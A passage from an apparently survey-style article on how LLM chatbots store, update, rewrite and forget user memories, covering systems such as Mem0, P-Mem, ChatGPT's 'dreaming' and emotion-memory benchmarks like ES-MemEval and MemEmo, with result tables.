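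*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a general shift from instructing models how to manage memory to training them to do it. One difficulty in training is that an early mistake affects everything that follows. If a model deletes an important fact in session 2, a sensible edit in session 9 may still lead to a wrong answer, and training will then discourage that edit. *Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by saving the memory at certain points and comparing several attempts that start from the same saved state. It also starts training on histories of 8 sessions, then moves to 16 and 32.

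The gradual lengthening made the biggest difference. The finished memory lacked 6.7% of the evidence that the questions required when training used it, and 46.5% when it didn't. The comparison from saved states had a smaller effect, since ordinary training with the same gradual lengthening left 10.2% missing. In all these tests, Qwen 2.5 7B managed the memory and GPT-OSS-120B answered the questions.

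Memory-R2 trains both an extractor, which picks out facts, and a manager, which decides how to update the memory. Training both gave answers with an F1 score of 49.7, which here measures word overlap with the reference answers. Training only the manager gave 45.3, and training only the extractor gave 28.3. This suggests that training helps update decisions more than extraction, although Memory-R2 draws the opposite conclusion and calls extraction the more fragile step.

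Memory-R2's instructions to its manager are much more cautious than Mem0's procedure. The manager may delete an entry only if a new fact proves it false, "not merely outdated", and an update must keep all earlier facts. For instance, when John the software engineer changes career, the entry becomes "John became a teacher, left software engineering". However, each entry may contain at most 20 words and only one fact, so after a few more career changes the manager would have to break one of these rules.

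### Deleting an old entry or marking it as superseded

The instruction to keep outdated facts reflects a wider change in how researchers treat old entries. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that a system should not resolve every conflict by keeping only the newest statement. The user's situation may have changed, as when someone moves house, and deleting the older statement then loses history. The user may instead be correcting something that was never true, in which case deleting it does little harm. Or both statements may hold in different situations, as with someone who drinks coffee at work and tea at home, and deleting the older one loses a fact that is still current.

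Systems now handle a replaced entry in roughly three ways. The table shows what each does to the entry "lives in New York" after the user moves to San Francisco.

| Method | The New York entry afterwards | Main risk | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete or overwrite | Gone | A mistaken update is permanent | Bae and colleagues' rule, Mem0 (2025) |
| Keep both as ordinary entries | Stored with its date | The chatbot uses the wrong one | Mem0 (2026) |
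| Mark as superseded | Stored, but out of ordinary searches | The system fails to connect the two entries | All-Mem, P-Mem |

Deletion keeps the profile short, and a chatbot can't repeat a deleted entry. But Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) announced in April that the system would only add entries from then on, because overwriting had sometimes erased key information and deletion had removed facts that mattered later. If both cities stay on record, a chatbot can understand that "your old neighborhood" refers to New York. Saving new facts also became faster, since the system no longer needs a separate model call to compare them with old ones.

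The store therefore keeps growing. Mem0 tells developers to expect this in its documentation and explains that the search now ranks current information higher. The system now decides which city is current when it searches the store, rather than when it saves an entry. Mem0's own results suggest that this remains difficult. On BEAM, a test with histories of up to ten million tokens, the new version scored 35.7 out of 100 for resolving contradictions at one million tokens, its lowest result in any category at that length. The company reports large gains over its old version on other tests, but it changed the search and began storing the assistant's own statements at the same time, so these results don't isolate the effect of no longer deleting entries.

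Marking an entry as superseded lets a system decide at once which value is current without losing the old one. *All-Mem* (2026) does this by hiding the old entry from ordinary searches and linking the new entry to it. Hiding the old entry helps because it can resemble a question more closely than its replacement does. In an example from *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026), a runner's best time over five kilometres is recorded plainly as 27:12, and months later she mentions in passing that it is now 25:50. A search for her best time may return the old figure because it was stated more plainly.

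The P-Mem system also records why an old value was replaced. It marks the value "superseded" if circumstances changed and "contradicted" if the value was wrong all along. A system that deletes old entries loses this distinction between stale and inaccurate information. P-Mem can also leave a conflict unresolved. If two messages name different rooms for the same meeting and nothing indicates which is right, it keeps both until a later message resolves the conflict.

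Links between versions let a system undo a mistake. Suppose a client's budget is $30,000, a later message raises it to $50,000, and a week afterwards the user says the increase was an error. P-Mem follows the link back and restores $30,000. In Qin and Lu's tests, it recovered the earlier value every time, while a system that overwrites old entries never did. This result follows almost directly from the design, since overwriting erases the earlier value.

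On LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed, using the links to drop superseded statements from the search results reduced the share of stale answers from 19.4% to 10.9%. Overall accuracy on LongMemEval was 52.6%, close to the 50.8% of the strongest system in the comparison.

A system can mark an entry as superseded only if it recognises that the new statement concerns the same attribute. If it files "5K PB" and "personal best over 5 km" as separate attributes, for example, it treats both times as current. In one test, the model that extracted facts produced 346 separate attributes where there should have been 239. P-Mem reduces this duplication by adding a check in which a model decides whether two similar names mean the same thing.

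Keeping the original text may matter at least as much as how a system treats the old entry. In *Mem++*, Yehia, Abdelkareem and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on 73 questions about the documents of an invented organisation, with GPT-4.1 mini writing the answers. On questions about decisions that were later replaced, the version of Mem0 that overwrites scored 40.8 out of 100, while Zep, which keeps old facts with the dates between which they held, scored 31.4. Mem++, which stores every document whole with its date and lets the answering model choose between versions, scored 67.7. Ordinary retrieval of long passages scored almost the same, at 66.1, and on questions about contradictions it scored 75.4 to Mem++'s 47.2. Company documents differ from personal chats, and 73 questions are few, but the results don't show a general advantage for systems that keep old facts with dates.

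A system that marks old entries as superseded instead of removing them can still fail to record how events are related. For the user with the cold, "The cold is better" would link to the archived entry "Has a cold and takes medicine", and "Went to the hospital" would link to "Plans to see a doctor". No link would connect the hospital visit with the cold, because neither statement replaced the other. The chatbot would still not know the reason for the visit unless it searched the archive or the original entry had said "plans to see a doctor about her cold".

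Deletion remains the right operation when the user asks for it. Someone who asks a chatbot to forget a diagnosis will probably not be satisfied if the system keeps it and marks it "superseded". The instructions in *AMA* (2026) allow the system to delete an entry only if the user explicitly wants it removed or declares it invalid. For other conflicts, the system changes only the detail that is out of date and keeps the rest.

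## Rewriting the whole profile as sessions and dates pass

Instead of editing entries one by one, a system can replace the whole profile after every session. A language model receives the old profile and the new transcript and writes a complete new version. If P(t) is the profile after session t and D(t) is the transcript of that session, then

P(t) = f(P(t−1), D(t)),

where f stands for the model together with its instructions.

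Rewriting the whole profile helps with some of the cases that pairwise editing can't handle. A model that reads all the entries together can combine back pain and a course of physiotherapy into one sentence, and it may recognize that a doctor's ban on alcohol ended with the illness. But the model also has to write out every entry again each time, even those unrelated to the latest session, so it may change or omit an entry such as "has a dog" that an editing rule would leave alone.

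### Recursive summarisation

In *Recursively Summarizing Enables Long-Term Dialogue Memory in Large Language Models*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2023) tested this method with GPT-3.5. They prompted the model to pick out the key traits in the old memory, look for new or changed ones in the session, combine the two and write the result in at most 20 sentences. They objected that Bae and colleagues' rule needs labelled training data and leaves a disjointed summary.

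The researchers tested rewriting on Multi-Session Chat and a machine-translated version of Bae and colleagues' Korean conversations. People rated replies in the fifth session from 0 to 2 for consistency with what the speakers had said before. Rewriting scored 1.45 on the first dataset and 1.70 on the second. MemoryBank, a system that summarises each session separately and then compresses the summaries into one, scored 1.40 and 1.68, so the human ratings differed little. The gap was much larger when GPT-4 compared pairs of replies on Multi-Session Chat. It chose rewriting in 48.2% of cases and MemoryBank in 11.9%.

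Five short sessions are an easy test of this method. If the profile is limited to 20 sentences and all 20 are full, the model must merge or drop something to add another fact. Earlier sessions affect the new profile only through the old one, so a dropped fact stays out unless the user mentions it again.

### How small losses add up

Suppose each rewrite keeps a particular fact with probability 0.98, independently of the other rewrites. The fact then survives n rewrites with probability 0.98ⁿ. The table also shows the result for a model that keeps the fact with probability 0.999 at each rewrite.

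| Number of rewrites | Fact survives (0.98 each time) | Fact survives (0.999 each time) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 99% |
| 50 | 36% | 95% |
| 100 | 13% | 90% |
| 365 | 0.06% | 69% |

If a system rewrites the profile after every session, someone who chats once a week will have had it rewritten 50 times in about a year, compared with about seven weeks if the system rewrites it every night.

Some facts are more likely than others to be lost for good when a profile is rewritten. If a user often talks about her dog, a lost entry about it soon returns, but a penicillin allergy she mentioned once may not. Suppose that half the facts in a profile are never lost and the other half survive each rewrite with probability 0.96. The average survival rate for the first rewrite is 0.98. After 50 rewrites, about 56% of the facts remain, compared with 36% if every fact had a 0.98 chance of surviving each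 rewrite. Among the vulnerable half, however, only 13% remain. A high average after one rewrite is therefore a poor guide to what happens to rarely mentioned facts, some of which are important.

### What the rewritten profiles get wrong

Wang and colleagues checked the final memories from 100 conversations by hand. They classed 2.7% of the content as fabricated, 3.2% as getting relationships wrong and 3.9% as missing details. In one case, a speaker had called the documentary *The Social Dilemma* the best film on Netflix, but the memory recorded only that they enjoyed watching TV, reading and listening to music. Some of the classifications are debatable. When a speaker said "I like to walk to work instead of driving so I see animals", the memory recorded that they "enjoys walking to work to see animals". The researchers counted this as fabricated, although it seems a fair summary. Because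 they checked only the final memories, they couldn't tell whether errors grow from one rewrite to the next.

Rewriting can also change the meaning of a fact without dropping it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising could intensify a mild preference until the chatbot acts against the user's wishes. For example, "prefers less spicy food" might become "dislikes spicy food" and then "can't eat spicy food". The paper proposes to measure this drift by converting the profile and a correct reference record into lists of numbers, as in retrieval, and calculating the distance between them. However, "plans to move" and "has moved" may well get similar lists, so a small distance doesn't guarantee that the profile is right.

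Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, tracked this kind of change through repeated rounds of extraction and merging. They started with memories that models had written from two sets of invented conversations, LoCoMo and HaluMem. They then counted changes to when an event happened and to its status, such as a plan that became an accomplished fact.

| Model | Wrong time, first extraction | Wrong time, round 4 | Wrong status, first extraction | Wrong status, round 4 |
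|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.4% | 69.7% | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.0% | 91.1% | 12.0% | 92.6% |

Taken at face value, Gemma's figures for time mean that each round spoiled about a quarter or more of the memories that were still correct, far more than the 2% in the calculation above. Liu and Zhao call the trend descriptive and don't attribute it to rewriting alone, because the set of memories and some of the settings also changed between rounds.

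One of their examples shows how small the wording changes can be. An invented user called Sharon Brown aspires to set up a sports academy and, separately, has supportive friends and contacts. The memory records her as actively building the academy with these people's support. A chatbot that reads this might ask how the building work is going.

An error in a profile can also lead to conversations that seem to support it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) separates error propagation, in which a wrong memory affects later behaviour, from error reproduction, in which that behaviour then shapes a new memory. The paper is about AI agents that learn from their own attempts at tasks, but the same could happen in a chat. If a profile wrongly records that a user wants a romantic weekend in Paris, the chatbot may suggest hotels there. The user asks what one of them costs, out of curiosity, and the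 chatbot takes the question as a sign of interest when it next rewrites the profile. Someone who then checks the entry against the transcripts will find some support for it.

### Going back to the original transcripts

A system that has kept the transcripts can leave the old profile out of the process and write each new one from the original conversations:

P(t) = g(D(1), D(2), …, D(t)).

A mistake in one version is then not carried directly into the next. If the model includes a given fact with probability 0.98 each time, the fourteenth and fiftieth profiles each still have a 0.98 chance of containing it, and a fact omitted from one version has the same chance of returning in the next.

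*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of the two methods, using notes about puzzles. The researchers chose 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. GPT-5.4 could solve all of them without notes. They gave it the correct solutions and had it write down lessons for later use. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions together, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds. But when it updated the lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 10 of the 19 by the tenth round. Both sets of lessons came from the same correct solutions, so the difference was due to how the model processed them.

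In a further test, also with GPT-5.4, Zhang and colleagues changed what the model could do at each update.

| What happened at each update | Puzzles solved later |
|---|---|
| The model could rewrite old notes | 43.2% |
| It could only add notes, but saw the old ones | 50.0% |
| It could add and delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| It could only add notes and didn't see the old ones | 70.0% |
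| The system kept the original attempts, without notes | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging step, but banning it gained only 6.8 points, and also hiding the old notes gained another 20. The old notes apparently influenced the new ones even when the model couldn't change them. Similarly, a profile entry that describes a user as anxious may affect how the model interprets her next conversation.

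More capable models had the same problem. When Zhang and colleagues gave several of them full control over their notes, GPT-5.5's score rose from 78% without notes to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still better than having no notes. It is unclear how far these results apply to user profiles, because a lesson about puzzles is a generalisation, and a fact such as "has two daughters" should be much easier to copy correctly. The closest equivalents to those lessons in a profile are general statements about a person, such as "prefers to work alone".

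The main drawback of rewriting from the originals is the amount of reading. With 50 sessions of 2,000 tokens each, updating step by step means reading 100,000 tokens of transcript. Rebuilding the profile from all the transcripts so far after every session means reading about 2.55 million. A compromise is to update step by step but rebuild from the transcripts after every tenth session, which means reading about 390,000 tokens. No fact then goes through more than ten passes in a row, so in the simple calculation its chance of being in the profile never falls below 82%.

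Rebuilding also has limits that more computing power won't remove. The company has to keep the transcripts, which some users won't want. Any kind of fact the model consistently overlooks will be missing from every rebuild. An entry may also disappear one week and return the next, for no reason the user can see.

Updating step by step and having a model check each new entry against the transcripts would take less computation, but current models are not very good at this checking. Liu and Zhao tested three on 391 memories, of which 78 lacked support in the earlier conversations or contradicted them. The models saw relevant passages from those conversations and had to check every claim and every connection between claims. Gemma accepted 59% of the bad memories, Qwen 77% and Llama-3.3-70B 88%. The hard cases often combined facts that were each true. More checking could also make a model reject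 valid memories. When the researchers gave Gemma four extra true statements to verify along with each valid memory, the share it accepted fell from 93.3% to 2.6%.

### Entries with dates

Rebuilding the profile from the transcripts also brings back outdated information. If a user gave one address in March and another in June, the model's input includes both at each rebuild, and the model needs the dates to tell which is current.

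A profile can also go out of date while nobody is talking to the chatbot. OpenAI gives the example of a user who is planning a birthday party for "next Saturday". A profile entry about the plan may be accurate on Monday but out of date by Sunday, when the party is over. A rewrite that runs only after a session can't correct the entry before the user comes back.

The simplest precaution is to replace relative dates with calendar dates when writing the entry. If the user says on Monday 8 June 2026 that they have a party "next Saturday", the profile should say 13 June. Some people would mean 20 June, so it may be worth asking. The chatbot can then compare the entry with the current date whenever it reads the profile.

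A *validity interval* gives the dates between which a fact held. Zep, a memory system from 2025, stores facts as links in a graph and can attach four dates to each one. These are when the fact became true, when it stopped being true, when the system recorded it, and when the system marked it as ended.

Suppose a user says on 10 March that she has lived in New York since 2019, and on 10 June that she moved to San Francisco on 2 June. The New York entry is then valid from 2019 to 2 June, and the database records that it was added on 10 March and closed on 10 June. The chatbot can use the first pair of dates to work out where she lived in May, and a developer can use the second to see why it recommended a restaurant in New York on 5 June, three days after she had left.

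Intervals work best for events that have a known end, such as a trip, a course or a ten-day antibiotic prescription. Ordinary software can mark these as ended on the right day without a language model. But people rarely say in advance when they will leave a job or stop liking a band. The end date for such a fact stays empty until a later conversation supplies it, and until then the system treats the fact as current.

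### Forgetting entries by age

When nobody knows the end date, a system can use age as a substitute. MemoryBank does this with a formula modelled on the forgetting curve, which the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured in the 1880s by testing how quickly he forgot lists of syllables:

R = e^(−t/S)

Here R is how much of the memory remains, from 1 down to 0, t is the time since the entry was last used, and S is its strength. Entries with a low R should be forgotten. S starts at 1, and each time the chatbot recalls the entry, S rises by 1 and t resets to 0. With t in days, R for an entry the chatbot has never recalled falls to e^(−1) = 0.37 after one day and to 0.0009 after a week. If the chatbot has recalled the entry four times, S is 5, and a week after the last recall R is e^(−7/5) = 0.25.

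This rule keeps the store small and favours subjects that the user returns to, but it can discard facts that are still true and keep ones that no longer are. A user who mentions a nut allergy once, in January, may have it for life, yet after 30 days without a recall its R is less than one in a trillion. Each recall also makes a fact harder to forget, even if it is out of date. If the user moved a month ago but the chatbot has recalled her old address nine times to suggest restaurants and shops, S is 10, and three days after the last recall R is still e^(−3/10) = 0.74.

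The formula makes more sense if S depends on the kind of fact. S might be a week for a cold and five years for an address, while an allergy or a place of birth would not fade at all. R then roughly estimates the probability that an entry is still true. After a year, R for an address would be 0.82, which might be a good time to ask "Are you still in New York?" instead of deleting the entry. Someone still has to choose the values of S, and they describe people in general, so addresses would get the same value for a student who may move three times as for a retired couple who stay in the same house.

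The rule is easier to defend when it only decides which entries the chatbot reads first. A mistake then does less harm, because the allergy is still in the store and a question about food can retrieve it.

### How ChatGPT's memory developed

ChatGPT has moved from separate notes to a profile that the system rewrites in the background. Its first memory feature, saved memories, came out in April 2024. ChatGPT wrote these notes only during a conversation, and OpenAI says the feature relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The company compares the result to talking with someone who took a few notes but forgot everything else. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* goes further and reports that the feature saved only what users explicitly told it to. That claim is hard to reconcile with a study of donated accounts, in which Dash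 and colleagues found that users had explicitly requested only 4% of the entries.

Saved memories also tended to go out of date. In April 2025, OpenAI added the first version of what it calls "dreaming", a background process that combines what seems useful from many past chats. For the next year it ran alongside saved memories, because it wasn't good enough to work alone.

The version OpenAI began releasing in June 2026 is built on dreaming. The Decoder describes a change from a list of separate facts to a connected prose profile, divided into areas such as work, hobbies and travel, which users can read and correct. OpenAI also cut the computing power needed to serve dreaming to free users to about a fifth. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, this would bring dreaming to free accounts for the first time.

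The new system also revises entries as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. The chatbot can then go back to recommending restaurants near the user's home.

This is a clear improvement on an entry that never changes, but it involves guessing from the date alone that the user took the trip. If she cancelled and never mentioned it, the update has turned a stale entry into an inaccurate one. Liu and Zhao count this kind of change, from plan to accomplished fact, as an error when the conversations don't support it. "You planned to go to Singapore in July 2026" would be safer and would prevent the restaurant mistake just as well.

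OpenAI tested all three generations on whether ChatGPT could recall facts, follow preferences and give the right answer when the passage of time mattered. Each score is the percentage of tasks ChatGPT completed successfully.

| Test | Saved memories (2024) | Saved memories and first dreaming (2025) | New dreaming (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5 | 67.9 | 82.8 |
| Following preferences | 31.4 | 55.3 | 71.3 |
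| Staying current over time | 9.4 | 52.2 | 75.1 |

All nine figures appear in *ChatGPT这个“做梦”功能，我希望所有AI都来抄* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (ifanr). The Decoder gives the same values for seven of them and omits the 9.4% and the 55.3%.

The 2024 system's low score of 9.4% is unsurprising, since it had no regular process for revising its notes as dates passed. Most of the improvement on this test came with the first version of dreaming, which added 42.8 points, while the second added 22.9. The newest system still failed on about a quarter of the time-sensitive prompts. OpenAI chose these prompts itself and describes them only in outline, so it is hard to know how often ordinary users would see such failures.

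OpenAI hasn't fully explained how dreaming works. According to its article, the process draws on chat history, which suggests that it can go back to the original conversations. But the article leaves out whether the model also reads the previous profile and how much of the history it covers each time, and the risk of accumulated loss depends on these details.

According to 爱范儿, Plus and Pro users can still choose the older saved memories on the web. ChatGPT ranks these entries by how recent they are and how often the user talks about related subjects, much as MemoryBank does, but it moves the less important ones into the background instead of deleting them. Users can raise or lower an entry's priority by hand, so someone with a nut allergy can keep that entry near the top.

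### Gemini and Claude

In August 2025, Google added a similar setting to Gemini that lets it learn details and preferences from past chats. In the announcement, Google mostly described what Gemini would remember and explained little about how it would revise an old preference when a user expressed a new one.

Claude has moved in almost the opposite direction to ChatGPT. It used to rewrite one summary every day, and now it saves separate topics during the chat, which makes new information available to the next conversation sooner. But a background process like ChatGPT's can revise an entry when a date passes, without waiting for the next chat.

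Separate topics may also limit the damage from a bad rewrite. If the system rewrites only the topic that has changed, a long conversation about a user's marathon training can't remove the allergy stored under her health. But a change in one part of life often affects another. If she gives up running because of a new job, the work and sport topics both need revising, and a system that updates only the work topic will keep suggesting training plans.

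## Recording emotions, needs and life events

An entry such as "has two daughters" stays true for years and means much the same in every conversation, but "is anxious" may be out of date by the evening. It is also of little use to a chatbot unless the profile also records what the person is anxious about. Most memory tests cover facts. *A-MBER* (2026) points out that well-known ones such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval don't check whether remembering someone's past helps a chatbot understand how they feel now.

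### Why facts are easier to store

Summaries of a user's feelings tend to leave out the cause. Kang, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Generation-Based and Emotion-Reflected Memory Update*, quote a designer who sometimes feels embarrassed because of past mistakes at work. The stored summary kept the job and the embarrassment but left out the mistakes. A chatbot that reads this summary can offer sympathy but wouldn't know to ask whether work is going better.

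People often only imply how strongly they feel. Someone who writes "I could kill my brother" may be mildly annoyed, and "bit of a rough week" may refer to the death of a parent.

A life event can change what later remarks mean. *ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented user who goes through a breakup and, months later, feels overwhelmed when a sister gets engaged. An engagement is normally good news, so a chatbot that has no record of the breakup will probably offer congratulations.

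Needs change too. A user who complains about a manager may want sympathy on Monday and help with a formal complaint on Thursday. An entry such as "prefers practical advice" would be right only on Thursday.

A system also has to decide which feelings to keep. *Memory Bear AI Memory Science Engine for Multimodal Affective Intelligence* (2026), a developer's report on its own product, describes a filter based on how strong a feeling is, whether it recurs, how important the context is and whether it matters for later decisions. Recurrence alone would be a poor test, since a user may mention a bereavement only once.

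Attitudes to particular things are easier to handle, because evidence about them builds up. The system in *Dynamic Affective Memory Management for Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) assigns each attitude a confidence level and adjusts it with every new remark. In one simulated test, the first ten remarks conflicted, and the system's confidence rose as later ones gradually came to agree. This method would suit someone's opinion of a restaurant better than their mood, because two conflicting remarks about a mood may both have been true when the person made them.

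Companion chatbots depend on remembering users' emotions, needs and life events more than most products do. According to *ZifaMem* (2026), forgetting a user's grief from last week harms the experience more than a badly worded sentence does. Treating year-old grief as fresh could be just as jarring. *ZifaMem* compares a running estimate of the user's feelings with one based only on the latest message, and warns that a plausible way of tracking feelings doesn't necessarily improve the replies.

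### What a usable entry contains

Suppose a user writes on 4 May, "I've barely slept since they announced the redundancies." A useful entry might look like this.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Feeling | Probably anxious (inferred); sleeping badly (stated) |
| Cause | Redundancies at work |
| Date | 4 May 2026 |
| Does it persist? | Likely until the company decides who will go; ask after that |

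The last field keeps the chatbot from treating the worry as permanent. It also gives the chatbot a reason to ask about work in June, when the user may feel relieved or may have lost their job.

PsyProbe, a Korean system for the early stage of counselling, records several of these details. In its memory, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *PsyProbe*, separate recent turns from an overall summary. The recent part lists events with their context and impact, and emotions with whatever triggered them. The overall summary has six headings:

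- the current problem
- what set it off
- what keeps it going
- long-standing vulnerabilities
- strengths and sources of support
- effects on daily life

It also contains a short narrative, the main emotions and any recurring themes. This separation lets a remark such as "I'm furious with my sister" influence the next reply without becoming part of the description of the person.

When updating the six headings, the model should leave the existing text alone unless the conversation contains direct evidence for a change, so one cheerful message shouldn't erase a problem that the user has described at length. The model can still fill in a heading by reasonable inference, but it must mark the text as inferred. It should also attach a short piece of evidence where possible and avoid diagnostic labels.

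However, the same rule can preserve a worry that has passed, because people rarely announce that they have stopped worrying. PsyProbe partly makes up for this by scoring each heading for gaps. It adds 0.40 if the heading is empty, 0.45 if the evidence is weak, 0.20 if the information has a weak source and 0.15 if the latest message didn't update it, up to a maximum of 1. It then prepares questions about the highest-scoring headings. In a product that people use for months, a similar score could lead the chatbot to ask "How are things at work now?", though the system would also need dates, which PsyProbe's fields don't include.

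Park and colleagues had 27 people discuss the same personal concern with PsyProbe (running on GPT-4o), with a simpler GPT-based chatbot and with a human counsellor. The counsellor rated PsyProbe's understanding of the core issue at 3.37 out of 5, compared with 1.15 for the simpler chatbot. Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally for empathy, at 3.84 and 3.77, while the counsellor scored 4.52. PsyProbe also plans its questions and revises its drafts, so the memory may account for only part of the gain in understanding. Each session lasted at most 20 minutes, which is too short to show whether the summary would stay accurate over weeks.

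### Merging entries instead of replacing them

Kang and colleagues object mainly to Bae and colleagues' four-label rule, in which REPLACE keeps only the new entry and DELETE removes both entries. If a user has COVID and then recovers, DELETE leaves no record of the illness. If the profile contains "I am traveling in Europe" and the user comes home to Korea, REPLACE leaves no record of the trip. The profile also loses the feelings and causes attached to these events.

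Their alternative is to write a new sentence that preserves what matters from both, such as "I traveled to Europe". They used this method to build KEEM (Keep Emotional and Essential Memory), a dataset based on Korean conversations of up to four sessions. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 did the work in three steps:

1. It read each session and its existing summary, and added the cause of any emotion that lacked one. It was not allowed to add emotions that the speaker hadn't expressed.
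2. It combined the earlier memory with the new summary, changing old sentences only where the new information required it.
3. It compared the result with all the conversations so far, and the researchers discarded any memory that failed this check.

In one case, the original summary recorded that a woman had been feeling anxious lately. The new version added that she was sleeping badly because her brother was thinking of expanding his hair salon during a recession. A chatbot using the new version could ask what her brother had decided.

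People checked 50 sessions and found emotions with their causes in 93% of the KEEM memories and 35% of the originals. In a separate comparison of 50 updates, evaluators preferred KEEM to the four-label rule 76% of the time. The researchers then gave several chatbots the different memories and tested them on a fifth session. The table shows the results for Llama 2 13B, with GPT-4 choosing the best reply. Lower perplexity is better.

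| Memory given to the chatbot | Perplexity | Share of votes for its reply |
|---|---|---|
| KEEM | 6.89 | 82% |
| All summaries, with nothing removed | 8.53 | 15% |
| Four-label rule | 10.51 | 3% |

Even a memory full of outdated statements did better than one from which the rule had removed them. But the researchers had designed the fifth session to bring up information that had changed, which favors a memory that keeps old information. In addition, the four-label rule processed the original summaries, which often left out causes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of merging.

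Merging can also introduce new errors. In a sample of 70 updates, 6 were faulty. One person had visited Yeosu, planned to visit Damyang next and later mentioned having been to Jeonju, but the merged entry gave Jeonju as the next destination. Another entry described a son as a high school student who had entered university. GPT-4 also sometimes deleted unrelated content, even when the researchers told it not to.

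If each update had the same 6 in 70 chance of an error, ten updates would introduce at least one error about 59% of the time. KEEM's conversations have at most four sessions, so they provide little evidence of how errors accumulate. A cautious design would keep the original sentences behind each merged entry so that a later check could restore details such as Damyang.

### Questions about a changing emotional history

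*ES-MemEval* tests whether models can follow a person's emotional life over more than a year. Its conversations come from EvoEmo, a dataset with 18 invented users and 401 sessions. Each user's history starts with several short emotional-support conversations, originally from different people. GPT-4o then invented a timeline of events and wrote further sessions, which human annotators reviewed. On average, a user has 22 sessions spread over 15 months, totaling only about 13,300 tokens.

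The 1,209 questions cover five abilities:

- extracting information (271 questions)
- reasoning about the order and causes of events (236)
- detecting conflicts between old and new information (226)
- describing the user's traits and current state (251)
- declining to answer when the history lacks the information (225)

Chen and colleagues compared models that read the history directly with models that received only the four most relevant sessions. GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 2. The table gives average grades for GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3.1, an open model with 24 billion parameters.

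| Ability | GPT-4o, history | GPT-4o, retrieval | Mistral, history | Mistral, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting information | 1.22 | 1.46 | 1.03 | 1.42 |
| Order and causes | 1.13 | 1.20 | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| Detecting conflicts | 1.00 | 1.46 | 0.96 | 1.32 |
| Describing the user | 1.13 | 1.19 | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| Declining to answer | 1.67 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.43 |
| All questions | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.01 | 1.27 |

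Retrieval helped most with finding facts and conflicts, probably because it put the relevant sessions close together. It helped GPT-4o much less with the order of events and with describing the person, which often depend on connecting information from several months. Part of retrieval's advantage may come from the researchers' 16,000-token cap on GPT-4o's input. Histories ranged from 11,000 to 19,000 tokens, so the model couldn't read the longest ones in full.

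GPT-4o became worse at declining to answer when it used retrieval. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra material made it overconfident. For instance, a model that retrieves four sessions about a user's family may guess the brother's job even if the user never mentioned it. But retrieval made Mistral better at declining, so the effect depends on the model.

Mistral's best grade also rose with the size of the retrieved pieces, from 1.15 for single turns to 1.20 for single exchanges and 1.27 for whole sessions. This makes sense if people reveal a problem gradually, describing the event in one message and their feelings about it ten messages later.

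Another 125 tasks required summaries across sessions. Here an event could be a decision, an emotional shift or a change in the person's situation. GPT-4o recovered 48.5% of the events in the reference summaries from the history and 54.3% with retrieval.

### With no memory, the full history or retrieval

In another part of the test, the models held 34 supportive conversations with a user played by GPT-4o. Mistral Small 3.1 scored the replies from 0 to 1 on how well they used relevant details from the user's past, and GPT-4o rated the conversations from 1 to 5.

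| Model and input | Use of details | Memory | Personalisation | Emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no memory | 0.29 | 1.84 | 3.32 | 2.79 |
| GPT-4o, full history | 0.36 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| GPT-4o, retrieval | 0.45 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral, no memory | 0.20 | 1.42 | 2.84 | 2.53 |
| Mistral, full history | 0.33 | 4.37 | 4.42 | 4.32 |
| Mistral, retrieval | 0.41 | 4.90 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

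Access to earlier sessions clearly helped. Both models also used more relevant details with retrieval than with the full history, although GPT-4o's perfect ratings do not show this difference. Those ratings are weak evidence because GPT-4o had written many of the earlier sessions, played the user and then judged its own conversations. People who checked a sample of Mistral's conversations also gave very high ratings, which suggests that high scores were too easy to get for the scale to distinguish between good systems.

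Even without long-term memory, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 2.95 out of 5 for it, largely because it invented plausible experiences for the user and the judge gave it credit for them. A real person would notice at once that these experiences had never happened.

Chen and colleagues found that, for four of the five models, the emotional-support rating rose more than the personalisation rating between no memory and full history. This doesn't really support their conclusion that emotional support depends less on memory than personalisation does. They reason that a model can fall back on general reassurance.

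### Memory systems and emotional detail

*ES-MemEval* compares raw transcripts with pieces of them, so it doesn't test systems that write their own notes. *MemEmo* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests five such systems: Mem0, Letta, MemOS, Mirix and Memobase. Every turn in its dataset has one of 49 emotion labels. A system should record who felt what, towards whom or what, why, and whether the intensity was low, medium or high.

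One sampled history has 95 sessions and about 179,000 tokens, and a longer version with added irrelevant material reaches a million tokens. The researchers tested how well each system recorded emotions, updated them, answered questions about them and detected conflicts. They also tested GPT-4o mini without a memory system, giving it no earlier conversation, the full history or only the correct evidence. GPT-4o mini also graded the results. Scores are out of 100, and those for the memory systems are averages across both lengths.

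| Source of information | Recording | Updating | Questions | Conflicts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier conversation | 0.0 | 17.3 | 54.3 | 29.7 | 25.3 |
| Mem0 | 13.0 | 22.2 | 60.2 | 10.8 | 26.5 |
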